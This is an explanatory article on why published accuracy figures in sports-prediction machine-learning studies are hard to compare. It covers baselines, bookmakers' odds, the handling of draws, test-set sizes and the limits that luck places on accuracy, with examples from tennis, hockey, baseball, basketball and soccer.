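# Why accuracy claims in sports-prediction machine-learning papers are often unreliable

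## What do sports-prediction studies measure, and how far apart are their results?

Sports-result prediction means forecasting who will win a match before it starts. Bookmakers need forecasts to set odds, bettors look for errors in those odds, and coaches want to know which parts of play are associated with winning. Statisticians have worked on the problem for decades. Machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in records of past matches and applies them to others, came later. The first machine-learning study of team sports appears to date from 1996, and the number of papers rose steeply from about 2009. Galekwa, Tshimula and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning in Sports Betting*, gathered 219 articles published between January 2010 and July 2024.

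Most sports-prediction papers report accuracy as their main result, meaning the share of predicted matches whose result the model got right. In *The Application of Machine Learning Techniques for Predicting Match Results*, Bunker and Susnjak (2022) reviewed 31 papers on team sports from 1996 to 2019 and found that the vast majority used this measure. In rugby union alone, published accuracies range from 46.1% to 93%.

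### One match through a typical study

To predict the result of a soccer match, a researcher first has to describe the match in numbers. Each number is an input to the model, called a "feature". *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction* (Bunker, Yeung and Fujii, 2024) surveys the kinds of features in use.

Past results usually enter as a rating, a number for a team's strength that changes after each match. The best-known system, Elo, comes from chess. Teams generally start at 1500, and the home team's chance of winning is

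1 / (1 + 10^(−(home rating − away rating) / 400)).

If the home team is rated 1600 and the visitors 1500, this gives 64%. After the match, the home team's rating changes by K × (result − 0.64), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant, often 20 or 32. With K at 20, a win adds 7.2 points and a draw subtracts 2.8, because 0.5 is below the expected 0.64. Pi-ratings, a system designed for soccer, give each team one rating for home matches and another for away matches, and adjust both according to how much the actual goal difference differed from the expected one.

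Researchers also use a team's shots, corners and fouls, but a match's totals aren't known until it ends, so they average each statistic over earlier matches. They don't agree on how many matches to include. One study of Dutch soccer got its best results with the previous 20, while a team in a 2017 forecasting competition settled on nine.

Bookmakers' odds are another common input. Suppose a bookmaker offers odds of 2.00 on the home team, 3.50 on the draw and 3.80 on the visitors, so that a winning bet of 1 on the home team returns 2.00. Dividing 1 by each of the odds gives 0.500, 0.286 and 0.263. These add up to 1.049, and the excess over 1 is the bookmaker's margin. Dividing each number by 1.049 removes the margin and gives odds-implied probabilities of 47.7%, 27.2% and 25.1%. Odds can reflect injuries, expert opinion and other people's bets, which a table of past scores doesn't include.

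Every match in the dataset, including Saturday's, is now a row of numbers. A model is a formula with adjustable parts, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit the known results of a set of matches called the training set. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight and converts the sum into a probability. A decision tree sorts matches by a series of yes-or-no conditions, and gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. Neural networks pass the inputs through layers of weighted sums. Bunker and Susnjak found neural networks in 65% of the studies they reviewed, but no evidence that these consistently beat the alternatives.

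The researcher then scores the model's forecasts on a test set of separate matches. For one of these matches, the model might give a 48% chance of a home win, 27% of a draw and 25% of an away win. The most likely outcome, a home win, becomes the prediction. If the match ends 1–1, the prediction counts as wrong, and it would get the same score if the model had given the home team a 95% chance of winning.

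In the earliest paper in the review, Purucker trained a neural network on a few weeks of the 1994 National Football League (NFL) season and predicted the winners of the following week's games. The network picked 10 of 14 winners in week 15 and 11 of 14 in week 16, for an overall accuracy of 75% (21 of 28).

### Choices that change the figure

Researchers make several decisions that an accuracy percentage alone does not reveal, including which outcomes the model can predict. In a two-class task it predicts a win or a loss, while in a three-class task it predicts a home win, a draw or an away win. Random guessing would be right about half the time in the first and a third of the time in the second, so the same percentage means different things in each.

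For soccer the choice matters a lot, because draws are common and models predict them poorly. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (Pitcan, 2026) analysed 7,220 matches from Italy's Serie A, of which 26.2% were draws. *Player-Team Heterogeneous Interaction Graph Transformer for Soccer Outcome Prediction* (2025) compares a new neural network with several older methods, and the best of them all reached only 37% on draws.

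Some researchers drop draws or merge them with another result, which raises their reported accuracy. Danisik, Lacko and Farkas reported 52.5% for English Premier League matches with draws included and 70.2% without them. Huang and Chang's network for the 2006 soccer World Cup scored 62.5% with three possible outcomes and 76.9% with two. Both World Cup figures are consistent with the same 40 correct predictions, divided by all 64 matches in the first case and by 52 in the second. If they were calculated this way, accuracy rose only because 12 matches were excluded.

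Researchers also decide whether to score a baseline on the same matches. A baseline is a simple or existing forecast that a new model must beat to show that it adds anything. Bunker and Susnjak list four common ones: picking the bookmakers' favourite, using experts' published picks, always predicting the most frequent result (usually a home win), and guessing at random.

Researchers must also decide which matches to use for training and which for testing. A random split assigns matches to the two sets by chance, regardless of date. In a chronological split, the model trains on earlier matches and predicts later ones, as a real forecaster would. Many researchers instead use cross-validation, in which they divide the data into parts and test on each part in turn after training on the others. Standard cross-validation also shuffles matches regardless of date. Shuffling is harmless in many fields,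 but matches in a season are not independent of one another. Davis, Bransen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Methodology and Evaluation in Sports Analytics* that such dependencies affect how researchers should partition sports data.

Finally, data leakage occurs when researchers build or test a model with information it would not have when making a real forecast. If the row for the Saturday match held the shots from that match instead of an average from earlier ones, the model would be using post-match information, and its score would be poor evidence of how well it could have predicted the result on Saturday morning.

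### The spread of published results

The table gives the accuracy of each study's best model, grouped by sport, and takes its figures from the tables in Bunker and Susnjak's review. It leaves out sports with a single result. Dataset sizes cover only the studies for which the review lists one.

| Sport and task | Number of results | Lowest | Highest | Matches in dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American football | 3 | 75% | 86% | 90 to 244 |
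| Basketball | 7 | 67% | 83% | 430 to 32,236 |
| Ice hockey | 3 | 59% | 91.8% | 517 to 1,230 |
| Rugby union | 4 | 46.1% | 93% | 48 to 498 |
| Soccer, three-class | 12 | 46% | 68% | 64 to 216,743 |
| Soccer, two-class | 4 | 69.5% | 76.9% | 64 to 2,280 |

Results should differ somewhat between sports. Bunker and Susnjak suggest that chance matters more in low-scoring sports, since one lucky goal can decide a match, and that evenly matched leagues are harder to forecast than competitions with a few dominant teams. Both ideas are plausible, but neither explains why results differ so much within the same sport, and sometimes within the same league.

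The gap between results is starkest in ice hockey. Two studies of the National Hockey League's 2012–13 season reached accuracies of 59% and 60.3%, while a 2019 study of the same league reached 91.8%. Hockey is a fairly low-scoring sport, so if chance matters more when scores are low, its accuracies should be near the bottom of the table, as the first two are.

The basketball accuracy figures are spread more evenly, from 67% to 83%. The lowest comes from 778 matches in one season of the National Basketball Association (NBA), the North American professional league. A study of about 4,000 NBA matches reached 67.8%. The highest comes from 430 NBA finals matches played between 1980 and 2017.

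Rugby union has the widest range, from 46.1% to 93%. The 93% comes from a simulation model of the 2003 World Cup, in which a few strong nations met many weak ones. The best model for the 2015 tournament got 74.4%. The 46.1% comes from English club rugby, where the teams are more evenly matched, but it is still strangely low, since random guessing would be expected to get 50% if the only outcomes were win and loss. The same two researchers, using the same seven inputs, got 57.9% for English soccer, where draws should have made prediction harder. Bunker and Susnjak call the comparison surprising but don't explain it.

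Results for three-class soccer are the most consistent in the field. Ten of the twelve fall between 46% and 59.2%. The other two are 62.5%, from the 64 matches of the 2006 World Cup, and 68%, from a dataset of 96 European Champions League matches. Newer league results are similar. The 2025 neural network mentioned above averaged 52.19%, and Pitcan's goal-based model correctly predicted 53.4% of 2,660 Serie A matches over the seven seasons to 2025–26. Tournament figures are still higher. In *WorldCup Arena* (2026), which tested large language models on a live tournament, the models averaged 63.9%. Three-class figures above 60% have therefore tended to come from short competitions. This could be because such competitions pair unequal teams or because luck can affect accuracy more over a small number of matches, but a reader cannot tell which from the percentage alone.

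### More data, but not more accuracy

The highest reported accuracies often come from the smallest datasets. Dataset sizes range from 48 to 216,743 matches. In soccer, the three highest three-class accuracies come from the three smallest datasets of known size, which have 96, 64 and 76 matches. The three soccer studies that used the largest dataset, which covers 52 leagues in 35 countries, reached 51.5%, 51.9% and 52.4%. In basketball and rugby union, the top result also comes from the smallest dataset. The pattern is reversed in American football and ice hockey, but each has only three results, none from more than 1,230 matches.

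Bunker and Susnjak conclude that more matches have not necessarily led to higher accuracy, and that the choice of inputs matters more. They may be right, since the 216,743-match dataset holds little beyond dates, teams and scores, and researchers using it found that accuracy levelled off as they added matches. But richer inputs alone would not explain why the smallest datasets so often yield the highest accuracy, and it is reasonable to suspect that the way models are tested contributes.

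The size of a dataset is also a poor guide to how much evidence supports an accuracy figure, because accuracy is measured only on the test set. The 48 rugby matches were the test set, and the model was trained on the four previous World Cups. The 216,743 soccer matches were used for training, and the accuracies just quoted come from 206 other matches, all scheduled for a ten-day period in the spring of 2017. A basketball study listed with 650 matches set aside 30 of them as "un-played" games for its final check, on which its best model averaged 74.3%. The largest of these studies is listed with several thousand times as many matches as the smallest, but the largest test set is only about seven times the size of the smallest.

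These differences don't show whether any particular figure is correct, but they make it unsafe to rank models by their published accuracy, even within a sport. *Dynamic Graph-Based Forecasts of Bookmakers' Odds in Professional Tennis* (2025) states that raw accuracies in tennis, where some tournaments are much more predictable than others, can't be compared fairly unless the models were trained and tested on the same data. Bunker and Susnjak add that studies of team sports usually differ in at least one respect, such as the dataset, inputs, seasons or definition of a result. Outside soccer, they found no generally accepted benchmark dataset that would keep these the same across studies.

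To interpret a claim of 75% or 90% accuracy, a reader needs to know which matches the model predicted and whether the teams were evenly matched. The reader also needs to know how many matches were in the test set, as opposed to the whole dataset, and how a bookmaker or a simple rule such as always picking the home team would have scored on the same matches. It also matters whether the model used any information that became known only after the match started. Finally, the study may have counted success as a correct winner with draws left out, a correct pick from three outcomes, or a probability close to the truth, and the reader needs to know which.

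## What would a simple rule or a bookmaker have scored on the same matches?

In 2014, betting favourites won about 57% of Major League Baseball (MLB) games and about 72% of men's professional tennis matches. A model that picked 65% of winners would therefore have beaten the favourites by about eight percentage points in baseball and trailed them by about seven in tennis. Guessing would have scored about 50% in both sports, because each match has two possible outcomes. A baseline scored on the same matches accounts for the difference in how often favourites win, but some baselines are much harder to beat than others.

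### Guessing and the most common result

Random guessing is the weakest baseline. Its average score depends only on the number of possible results, so it is the same whether the matches were easy or hard to predict.

A slightly more demanding baseline is to predict the most common result every time. Machine-learning software includes this as the Zero Rule, which finds the most frequent result in the training set and predicts it for every match in the test set. In team sports that is usually a home win, and the rule's accuracy is then the share of test matches that the home team won. In a competitive league without draws, Bunker and colleagues expect home wins to outnumber away wins only slightly, which would put the rule a little above 50%. Draws lower the figure in soccer. Of the Serie A matches that Pitcan analysed, 26.2% were draws. If home and away teams had each won half of the other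 73.8%, always picking the home team would have scored 36.9%, and home advantage raises the figure from there. In most tennis matches neither player is at home, so there is no home win to predict.

The most common result also depends on how researchers arrange the data. Pathak and Wadhwa, whose work Bunker and Susnjak review, built a separate model for each national team in one-day cricket. If a team wins 70% of its matches, its model can reach 70% accuracy by predicting a win every time. Pathak and Wadhwa therefore reported "balanced accuracy", which averages the share of wins and the share of losses that a model predicts correctly. Always predicting a win scores 50% on this measure, and their best model averaged 61.7%.

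Odachowski and Grekow changed the baseline differently, by selecting equal numbers of home wins, draws and away wins (372 of each). Always predicting a home win would have scored 33.3% on those matches. Their model's 46% is the lowest of the three-class soccer results in the table above, but it beat that rule by almost 13 points. Their sample also had a larger share of draws, which are hard to predict, than a real season does.

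### Rankings, ratings and experts

Picking the higher-ranked side requires only a public ranking, and it works well in tennis. Kovalchik (2016), in *Searching for the GOAT of tennis win prediction*, found that the higher-ranked player won 68.1% of 2,395 matches from the 2014 men's tour. In *Dynamic Graph-Based Forecasts of Bookmakers' Odds in Professional Tennis*, Penn, Michael and Bhatt report that picking by official ranking was right in 69.7% of 1,684 men's and women's matches at major tournaments in 2024 and 2025. A tennis model with 65% accuracy may therefore be less accurate than this rule.

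An Elo baseline picks the side with the higher rating. It needs only dates and results, but it takes account of who each opponent was. FiveThirtyEight, a data-journalism website, developed a tennis version in which K, the number that controls how far a rating moves after a match, shrinks as a player gains experience:

K = 250 / (matches played + 5)^0.4

K is 131 for a player's first match and 39 after 100 matches, so a newcomer's rating adjusts quickly, while one upset changes an established player's rating much less.

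Some researchers compare their models with human experts instead. The best model for the 2003 rugby World Cup scored 44.5 out of 48, or 93%, but 42 experts predicted the same matches and averaged 40.7, or 85%. One of them got 46 right. Most of the model's score therefore came from matches that informed people found easy to predict. In English club rugby, the reported accuracy was only 46.1%, but the models still outperformed human experts. This suggests the researchers may have set a harder task than naming the winner.

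Expert predictions are an inconsistent baseline because some experts predict better than others. Butler, Butler and Eakins compared experts with laypeople over three English Premier League seasons and found that former professional players were especially good at predicting results. A researcher who compares a model with a weak panel, or with one newspaper's picks for a few dozen games, is using a baseline that is easy to beat.

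### The bookmaker's favourite

The bookmaker's favourite is usually the hardest of these baselines to beat. A researcher finds it by converting the odds to probabilities, as in the soccer example earlier. Bunker and colleagues give a case with two possible results, in which the odds are 1.34 for team A and 3.02 for team B. Dividing 1 by each gives 0.746 and 0.331, which add up to 1.077. Dividing each number by that sum gives probabilities of 0.693 and 0.307, so the baseline predicts a win for A. The second division can't change which number is larger, so a researcher who only wants the favourite's accuracy could skip it. Anyone who compares probabilities needs it, because without it the bookmaker would seem to give team A a 74.6% chance instead of 69.3%.

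Simple division removes the same proportion from every price, but bookmakers may not add their margin that way. Kovalchik instead used a correction that Shin published in 1993, which an earlier comparison had found to be more accurate. Kovalchik also combined the prices of seven bookmakers by converting each bookmaker's probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), averaging these, and converting the average back into a probability.

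In soccer, a draw is almost never the most likely result, even when it is quite likely. The favourite rule therefore gets nearly every draw wrong, as many models do.

### Opening and closing odds

Bookmakers change their odds until the match begins. Opening odds are the first they offer, and closing odds are the last before kickoff. In between, a club may reveal that its main striker is injured, or heavy betting on one side may persuade the bookmaker that the odds were too generous. Odachowski and Grekow recorded soccer odds every ten minutes for the ten hours before each match, and used the size and variability of the changes as inputs to their models.

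How hard a bookmaker's odds are to beat depends on when they were recorded. Closing odds can reflect everything known when the market opened plus whatever emerged later, so they should be the stronger forecast. If a model makes its prediction on Thursday from results up to the previous weekend, and a researcher compares it with Saturday's closing odds, the bookmaker has had two more days of news. If the model instead uses the official line-ups, which teams announce shortly before kickoff, a comparison with opening odds favours the model. When a paper mentions only "bookmaker odds", the reader can't tell which side the comparison favours.

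Penn and colleagues note that before a tennis tournament starts, bookmakers usually offer match odds only for the first round, because nobody knows who will meet in the second. Someone who forecasts the whole tournament in advance therefore has a harder task than a bookmaker who sets new odds before each match.

### Tennis

Kovalchik's study is a good example of a fair comparison. It tested 11 published forecasting methods on the same 2,395 matches, with bookmakers as the benchmark. Every method used data from the 52 weeks before the match, except for a few inputs such as career wins. Kovalchik also ran a second version of the FiveThirtyEight ratings that used data from players' whole careers.

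No method beat the bookmakers overall. Penn and colleagues restate the results as gaps from the bookmakers' score, and their figures imply an accuracy of 72% for the bookmakers, 70% for Elo and 67% for the best "point-based" model. Point-based models estimate each player's chance of winning a point on serve and use that to calculate the chance of winning the match. They use much more detailed data than a ranking does, but even the best one was less accurate than always picking the higher-ranked player, which would have been right 68.1% of the time.

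Accuracy also depended on who was playing. FiveThirtyEight's ratings predicted the winner in 75% of matches involving the top players, which was competitive with the bookmakers. For lower-ranked players, the figure was 59% with one year of data and 64% with full careers. A researcher could therefore raise a model's reported accuracy by ten percentage points or more by testing it mainly on top players. This may partly explain why bookmakers did better at the 2024 and 2025 majors, where they picked 74.1% of winners. Men also play best-of-five-set matches at those tournaments, which leaves less room for luck.

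A more recent study shows how comparison with Elo can make a model's accuracy look less impressive. Poudel, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Benchmark of Machine Learning and Deep Neural Networks*, trained models on earlier men's matches and tested them on later ones. The best of ten standard machine-learning methods scored 66.3%, only 0.4 percentage points above the 65.9% for Elo alone. Seventeen neural networks all scored between 66.15% and 66.22%, though the largest had about 100 times as many adjustable parameters as the smallest. When the researchers added Elo ratings to the inputs of some of the standard methods, the best score rose to 67.5%.

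Poudel and colleagues cite 70–72% as the usual accuracy of betting odds, but they did not score bookmakers on their own test matches. The figure could be several points off for those matches. Elo, for example, scored 70% on Kovalchik's matches and 65.9% on Poudel's, partly because the matches and the versions of Elo differed. Poudel's match counts are also unclear, because the训练, validation and test sets add up to 495,374 rows, although the paper describes a dataset of 266,276.

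### Basketball

Cao (2012), in *Sports Data Mining Technology Used in Basketball Outcome Prediction*, trained four models on five NBA seasons. The inputs included averages from each team's last ten home or away games, days of rest, and the previous season's record. Bunker and Susnjak report that Cao's accuracy was 67.8%, slightly below the 69.6% of the best expert predictions on TeamRankings, a forecasting website.

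Those two figures come from different games. The 67.8% is from a test set that Cao drew at random from the five seasons. Cao then applied the same model to 966 games from the following season, 2010–11, and it predicted 69.67% correctly. TeamRankings scored 69.6% over the same part of that season, a difference of about one game. The site's predictions came from an algorithm that combined several models with trends and breaking news, not from a panel of human experts. A simpler TeamRankings forecast based on team ratings scored 68.2%.

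Cao concluded that the model was as effective as a leading commercial one, and on these games it was. The comparison doesn't show whether either model could match the bookmakers, because Cao didn't calculate how often the betting favourite won them.

### Baseball

Baseball is much harder to predict. In *Predicting Win-Loss outcomes in MLB regular season games*, Soto-Valero (2016) used ten seasons of data and built a separate model for each of the 30 teams. The best method averaged 58.9% accuracy in cross-validation, which Bunker and Susnjak list as 59%.

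Soto-Valero also trained the same method on the 2005 to 2013 seasons and tested it on 2014, alongside the betting odds. Averaged over the 30 teams, the model scored 54.7% and the odds 56.6%. The odds did better for 19 teams and the model for 11. A statistical test gave a p-value of 0.066, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and Soto-Valero concluded that the approach could be considered competitive with the betting market. This reading is generous, because the model was almost two points behind and a non-significant result is not evidence that it was as good as the odds. The 58.9% is higher than the odds' score, but it comes from a different test on different seasons.

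*Exploring and Selecting Features to Predict the Next Outcomes of MLB Games* (Li, Huang and Li, 2022) reported 65.75% accuracy for the 2015 to 2019 seasons and concluded that its method surpassed those of earlier studies, which had reached between 55% and 62%. The result is also about nine points higher than the accuracy of picking the betting favourite in 2014. Perhaps those five seasons were unusually predictable, or the model used information that the odds didn't reflect. Scoring the favourites on the same games would help to show which. If they also won about 65% of the time, the model added little. If they won 57%, readers would have good reason to examine how Li and colleagues tested it.

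### Soccer

Tax and Joustra tested how much a model could add to bookmakers' odds. They tried nine learning methods on three sets of inputs, using matches from the Dutch top division between 2000 and 2013. Bunker and Susnjak report a best accuracy of 54.7% with public data such as past results, 55.3% with the odds alone, and 56.1% with both. None of the differences was statistically significant. The accuracies with public data and with odds were within a percentage point of each other, so most of what could be predicted was available from either source, and combining them helped little if at all.

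Baboota and Kaur put more work into the inputs for their Premier League model. They measured a team's recent results as the points it had won in its last six matches divided by 18, the maximum possible. They also gave every team a "form" score of 1 at the start and, after each match, transferred part of the loser's score to the winner. If two teams on 1 met, the winner moved to 1.33 and the loser to 0.67. They used these and other inputs in a gradient-boosting model, one of the strongest methods available, but according to Bunker and colleagues they could not outperform the bookmakers. Bookmakers' odds are not especially accurate in soccer, since their favourites won 51.9% of the matches in the 2017 forecasting competition.

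The table shows how a model with 65% accuracy would compare with a strong baseline in each sport.

| Sport | Baseline | Matches | Baseline accuracy | Model with 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | Higher-ranked player | Men's tour, 2014 | 68.1% | 3.1 points worse |
| Tennis | Bookmakers' favourite | Men's tour, 2014 | 72% | 7 points worse |
| Basketball | TeamRankings algorithm | NBA, 2010–11 | 69.6% | 4.6 points worse |
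| Baseball | Betting favourite | MLB, 2014 | 56.6% | 8.4 points better |
| Soccer, three-class | Model using only odds | Dutch league, 2000–2013 | 55.3% | 9.7 points better |

These baselines cover particular seasons and would shift somewhat in others, but the gaps between sports are large enough that the ordering is unlikely to change much. An accuracy of 65% is poor in tennis or basketball but would be extraordinary in baseball or three-class soccer, where the first thing to check would be whether the test was flawed.

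### Are odds a fair baseline?

One objection to using odds is that they reflect information the model lacked. At Wimbledon in 2025, the model built by Penn and colleagues gave Jordan Thompson a 65% chance against Benjamin Bonzi, while the bookmakers gave him 38%. Thompson had withdrawn injured from another tournament less than two weeks earlier, and only the bookmakers could take that into account. Thompson won, but their lower estimate was a reasonable response to the injury.

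Bookmakers may also have commercial reasons to set odds that differ from their best forecast. At the same tournament, they gave Pedro Martinez, ranked 52nd, only a 27% chance of beating the British player George Loffhagen, ranked 293rd, but Martinez won. Penn and colleagues suspect that the bookmakers were limiting their losses if many people bet on the home player, or trying to attract British bettors. Doubts about Martinez's fitness could also explain the odds, so the example is not conclusive.

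Whether bookmakers' odds are a fair baseline depends on what a paper claims. They are fair if it claims that its model produces useful forecasts, because anyone can look up the odds before the match, and a model without team news is less useful for lacking it. If a paper claims that a neural network learns more from past results than older methods do, the fair baseline is an Elo or similar rating calculated from the same results. Such a network could be an advance even if its forecasts are worse than the bookmakers'. A paper that reports both baselines lets readers judge both claims.

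A model that has bookmakers' odds as an input can match the bookmakers simply by learning to pick the favourite, so its accuracy means little unless the reader knows how accurate the odds were by themselves. *TENİS MAÇ SONUCU TAHMİNLEME*, a study of tennis prediction, reports an accuracy of 70.5%, and its most informative input was the average probability implied by bookmakers' odds. Purucker's NFL network also had betting odds among its six inputs, and adding them improved its initial results.

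Models tend to gain little over the bookmakers' odds. Penn and colleagues compared several published tennis models with the bookmakers, and the only one that beat them used odds as an input. Its advantage was 0.1 percentage points over 3,996 matches, or about four extra correct predictions. Their own model, trained only on the odds of past matches, correctly predicted 1,237 of the 1,684 matches at the majors, 12 fewer than the bookmakers.

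Using odds as an input can still make sense for someone who only wants the most accurate forecast. Bunker and colleagues advise against it when the aim is to beat the bookmaker, since a bettor profits only when the model's forecast differs from the odds and is right. A model that needs closing odds also can't make a forecast until the market is about to close, when the bookmaker's own forecast is already available.

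## How many matches could a perfect forecaster get right?

Chance limits how accurately anyone can predict a set of matches, and a bookmaker's score shows only what someone has achieved within that limit. If a hockey team has a 60% chance of winning, the best prediction is that it will win, but over many such games that prediction will be wrong 40% of the time, however good the model is. If p is the home team's true chance of winning, the best possible pick is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The highest accuracy anyone can expect over a season is the average of that larger number across all the games.

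For example, if favourites' true chances of winning range evenly from 50% to 75%, a forecaster who knew every chance exactly would pick the right winner in 62.5% of games on average. Luck could push the score higher in one season, but not reliably. When a match has three possible results, the limit is the average probability of the most likely result, which can be below 50%.

Nobody can observe a match's true probabilities because each match happens only once, so researchers estimate the cap on accuracy from league tables or betting odds.

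### What league tables reveal about luck

Weissbock (2014) took up this question in a master's thesis, *Forecasting Success in the National Hockey League*, after a model stopped improving. Before each of 517 games in the 2012–13 season, a script had collected 12 statistics about each team, such as goals scored and conceded so far and an estimate of puck possession. The best neural network reached 59.4% accuracy in cross-validation, and a vote among three models reached 59.8%. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Use of Performance Metrics to Forecast Success in the National Hockey League* (Weissbock, Viktor and Inkpen), reported 57.8% to 59% on a held-out third of the games. Three inputs (home or away, goals conceded and goal difference) did about as well as all 12, and adding betting odds made no difference.

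Weissbock then simulated two leagues with the NHL's 30 teams and 82-game schedule. The stronger team won every game in one league, and a coin flip decided every game in the other. The standard deviation of the teams' win percentages measures how far a typical team finishes from the average. It was 0.30 in the all-skill league, where the best team won every game and the worst lost every game. It was only 0.053 in the coin-flip league, where luck alone separated the teams. Real NHL teams had a standard deviation of 0.09 over the seven seasons from 2005–06 to 2011–12, much closer to the coin-flip league.

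The next step was to mix the two leagues, so that a coin flip settled some games and the stronger team won the rest. Weissbock simulated 10,000 seasons for each mixture and looked for the one whose records matched the real NHL's. The best match had 76% luck and 24% skill. A perfect forecaster would get all of the skill games right and half of the coin flips:

0.24 + 0.76 / 2 = 0.62

This gives a cap of 62%, about two points above Weissbock's own model. A hand calculation also comes close to the observed spread of 0.09. Skill contributes 24% of 0.30, or 0.072, and luck contributes about 0.053. Independent sources of variation combine through their squares, so the total is √(0.072² + 0.053²), or 0.089.

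Weissbock also cites an estimate that luck explains 38% of the variation in NHL standings. This is compatible with the idea that luck decides 76% of games, because good and bad luck partly cancel out over a season. Coin flips over 82 games produce a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 0.25 / 82, or 0.0030, which is 38% of the observed 0.0081.

The simulation unrealistically gives the stronger team the same 62% chance in every game, whether the league's best team is playing the second best or the worst. If a team's chance instead rises gradually with the gap in strength, the same standings imply a lower cap on accuracy. The 0.072 is then the standard deviation of the teams' underlying win rates, and the difference between two randomly chosen teams has a standard deviation of 0.072 × √2, or 0.102. If the differences follow a bell curve, their average size is about 0.8 times that,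 or 0.081, so the better team would win about 58% of the time.

The sample is also fairly small, with 210 real records (30 teams over seven seasons). By a rough calculation, sampling error alone could put Weissbock's cap between 60% and 64%.

### How often does the better team win?

Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How often does the best team win?*, estimated team strength from betting odds instead. They collected odds from 2006 to 2016 for nearly every regular-season game in four North American leagues, including 12,990 NHL games. To check the odds, they sorted games into ten groups by the home team's chance of winning implied by the odds, and compared expected with actual wins. They found no evidence of a mismatch in any league, so they treated the odds as true probabilities and used them to estimate each team's strength week by week. They drew two teams at random from a random week,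 calculated the better team's chance of winning, and repeated this 1,000 times.

The paper reports the better team's median chance of winning, but the highest accuracy a forecaster can expect is the mean of that chance. The mean can be calculated from the paper's measure of parity, R, which is 1 if every game is a coin flip and 0 if every result is certain. R is twice the weaker team's average chance of winning, so the better team's average chance is 1 − R/2. For NHL games on neutral ice, R is 0.84, so the better team's average chance is 58%, the same as the figure from the league table when chances rise gradually.

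| League | Median chance, neutral venue | Mean chance, neutral venue | Mean chance, better team at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 67% | 67% | 76.5% |
| NFL | 64% | 65% | 72.5% |
| NHL | 57% | 58% | 63.5% |
| MLB | 56% | 56.5% | 60.5% |

The cap for a real season lies between the last two columns, because the better team plays away about half the time and home advantage then works against it. In the NHL, a home team has a 55.5% chance against an equally strong visitor. Adding that advantage to the bell-curve calculation gives a cap of about 59%. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) similarly estimates that the weaker team wins 41% of NHL games and 44% of MLB games.

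Li and colleagues reported 65.75% accuracy for MLB. According to the baseball row, that is about five points higher than a perfect forecaster could expect even if the better team were at home in every game. The two sets of seasons only partly overlap, but the gap makes it less likely that unusually predictable seasons explain the result.

Aoki, Assunção and Vaz de Melo (2017), in *Luck is Hard to Beat*, applied the league-table idea to 1,503 seasons of basketball, volleyball, soccer and handball in 84 countries. For each season they calculated

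φ = (observed variance − variance from luck) / observed variance,

where the variance from luck assumes equally skilled teams but allows for home advantage and draws. A φ near 0 means that luck could account for the whole table, and a φ near 1 means that differences in skill dominate it. Luck alone could explain 18% of handball seasons and 7% of soccer seasons, but no basketball seasons. Bunker and Susnjak cite the 18% as a share of matches, which makes single results sound much less random than they are.

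The NBA's φ was above 0.95 in every season, yet Aoki and colleagues estimate that the less skilled team won 36% of games, including 45% of those it played at home. Someone who always picked the more skilled team would therefore have been right 64% of the time. A forecaster who accounted for home advantage could do better by sometimes picking a slightly weaker home team, and TeamRankings scored 69.6% in 2010–11. A short season can also make a league look less predictable than it is. *Ludometrics* (2018) notes that an earlier analysis of whole seasons had rated the NFL high in luck because its teams play so few games.

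### How much the cap can vary

Zimmermann (2015), in *Exploring chance in NCAA basketball*, argues that the coin-flip simulation doesn't suit American college basketball, where about 340 teams play at most 40 games each and strong teams fill out their schedules with easy opponents. Two ways of matching the simulation to real records from the 2008 season put the highest possible accuracy at 79% and 73.75%. A statistical test rejected neither, although both simulated distributions looked quite different from the real one.

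Zimmermann instead grouped teams with similar statistics and counted how often each group beat each of the others, home and away. In one pairing, the stronger group won 232 of its 280 home games, so a forecaster who knew only the groups and the venue could get at most 82.9% of those games right. Averaging over the real schedule gave caps between 71% and 76%, depending on the season and the grouping. An existing rating system, which used more detailed information than the groupings, scored 73.1% in 2012, slightly above one of the two caps for that season (72.6%). An accuracy a point or two above an estimated cap is therefore not suspicious in itself.

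Caps also differ between leagues in the same sport. Weissbock repeated the hockey simulation for ten other leagues and got caps from 60.5% in the American Hockey League, where teams are evenly matched, to 76.5% in Australia's league. The NHL, which has limited team spending on players since 2005, is near the bottom of this range at 62%. The thesis's best model for each league fell 2 to 12 percentage points short of that league's cap.

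The cap is also higher for a series of games than for a single game. A team with a 62% chance of winning each game has a 75% chance of winning a best-of-seven series, because it can lose up to three games and still win the series. Weissbock's model for playoff series reached almost 75% accuracy, on data from only 90 series. Most or all of the difference between that result and 59.8% could come from series being easier to predict than single games.

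### The 91.8% result in ice hockey

*A game-predicting expert system using big data and machine learning* (Gu and colleagues, 2019) reported 91.8% accuracy on hockey games, about 30 points above either estimate of the maximum possible accuracy for the NHL. Even with only 100 test games, luck in which games were chosen couldn't plausibly explain a gap that large.

In Weissbock's simulation of an NHL where the stronger team wins 91.8% of games, the best team wins about 75 of its 82 games, and the standard deviation of win percentages is about 0.25 instead of 0.09. In the real NHL, nearly all teams won between 26 and 56 games.

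A cap calculated from league tables considers only each team's general strength, so a forecaster who knew about nightly changes, such as a team resting its main goalkeeper, could beat it. Betting odds can reflect such news, and they still imply a cap of about 59%. Even if teams given a 60% chance by the odds win 60% of the time, a better-informed forecaster might be able to tell which of them will win. To reach 91.8%, however, that forecaster would have to foresee most of what bookmakers and bettors treat as luck.

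Other attempts to predict NHL games have come nowhere near this. Weissbock and Inkpen (2014), in *Combining Textual Pre-game Reports and Statistical Data for Predicting Success*, combined team statistics with the previews that the league's website publishes before each game. A model using the statistics scored 58.6%, one using the words in the previews scored 57.3%, and one counting positive and negative words scored 54.4%. A majority vote among the three reached 60.25%, while always picking the home team would have scored 56%. Over 498 games of the following season, a hockey prediction website got 58.0% right and the betting favourites won 59.4%.

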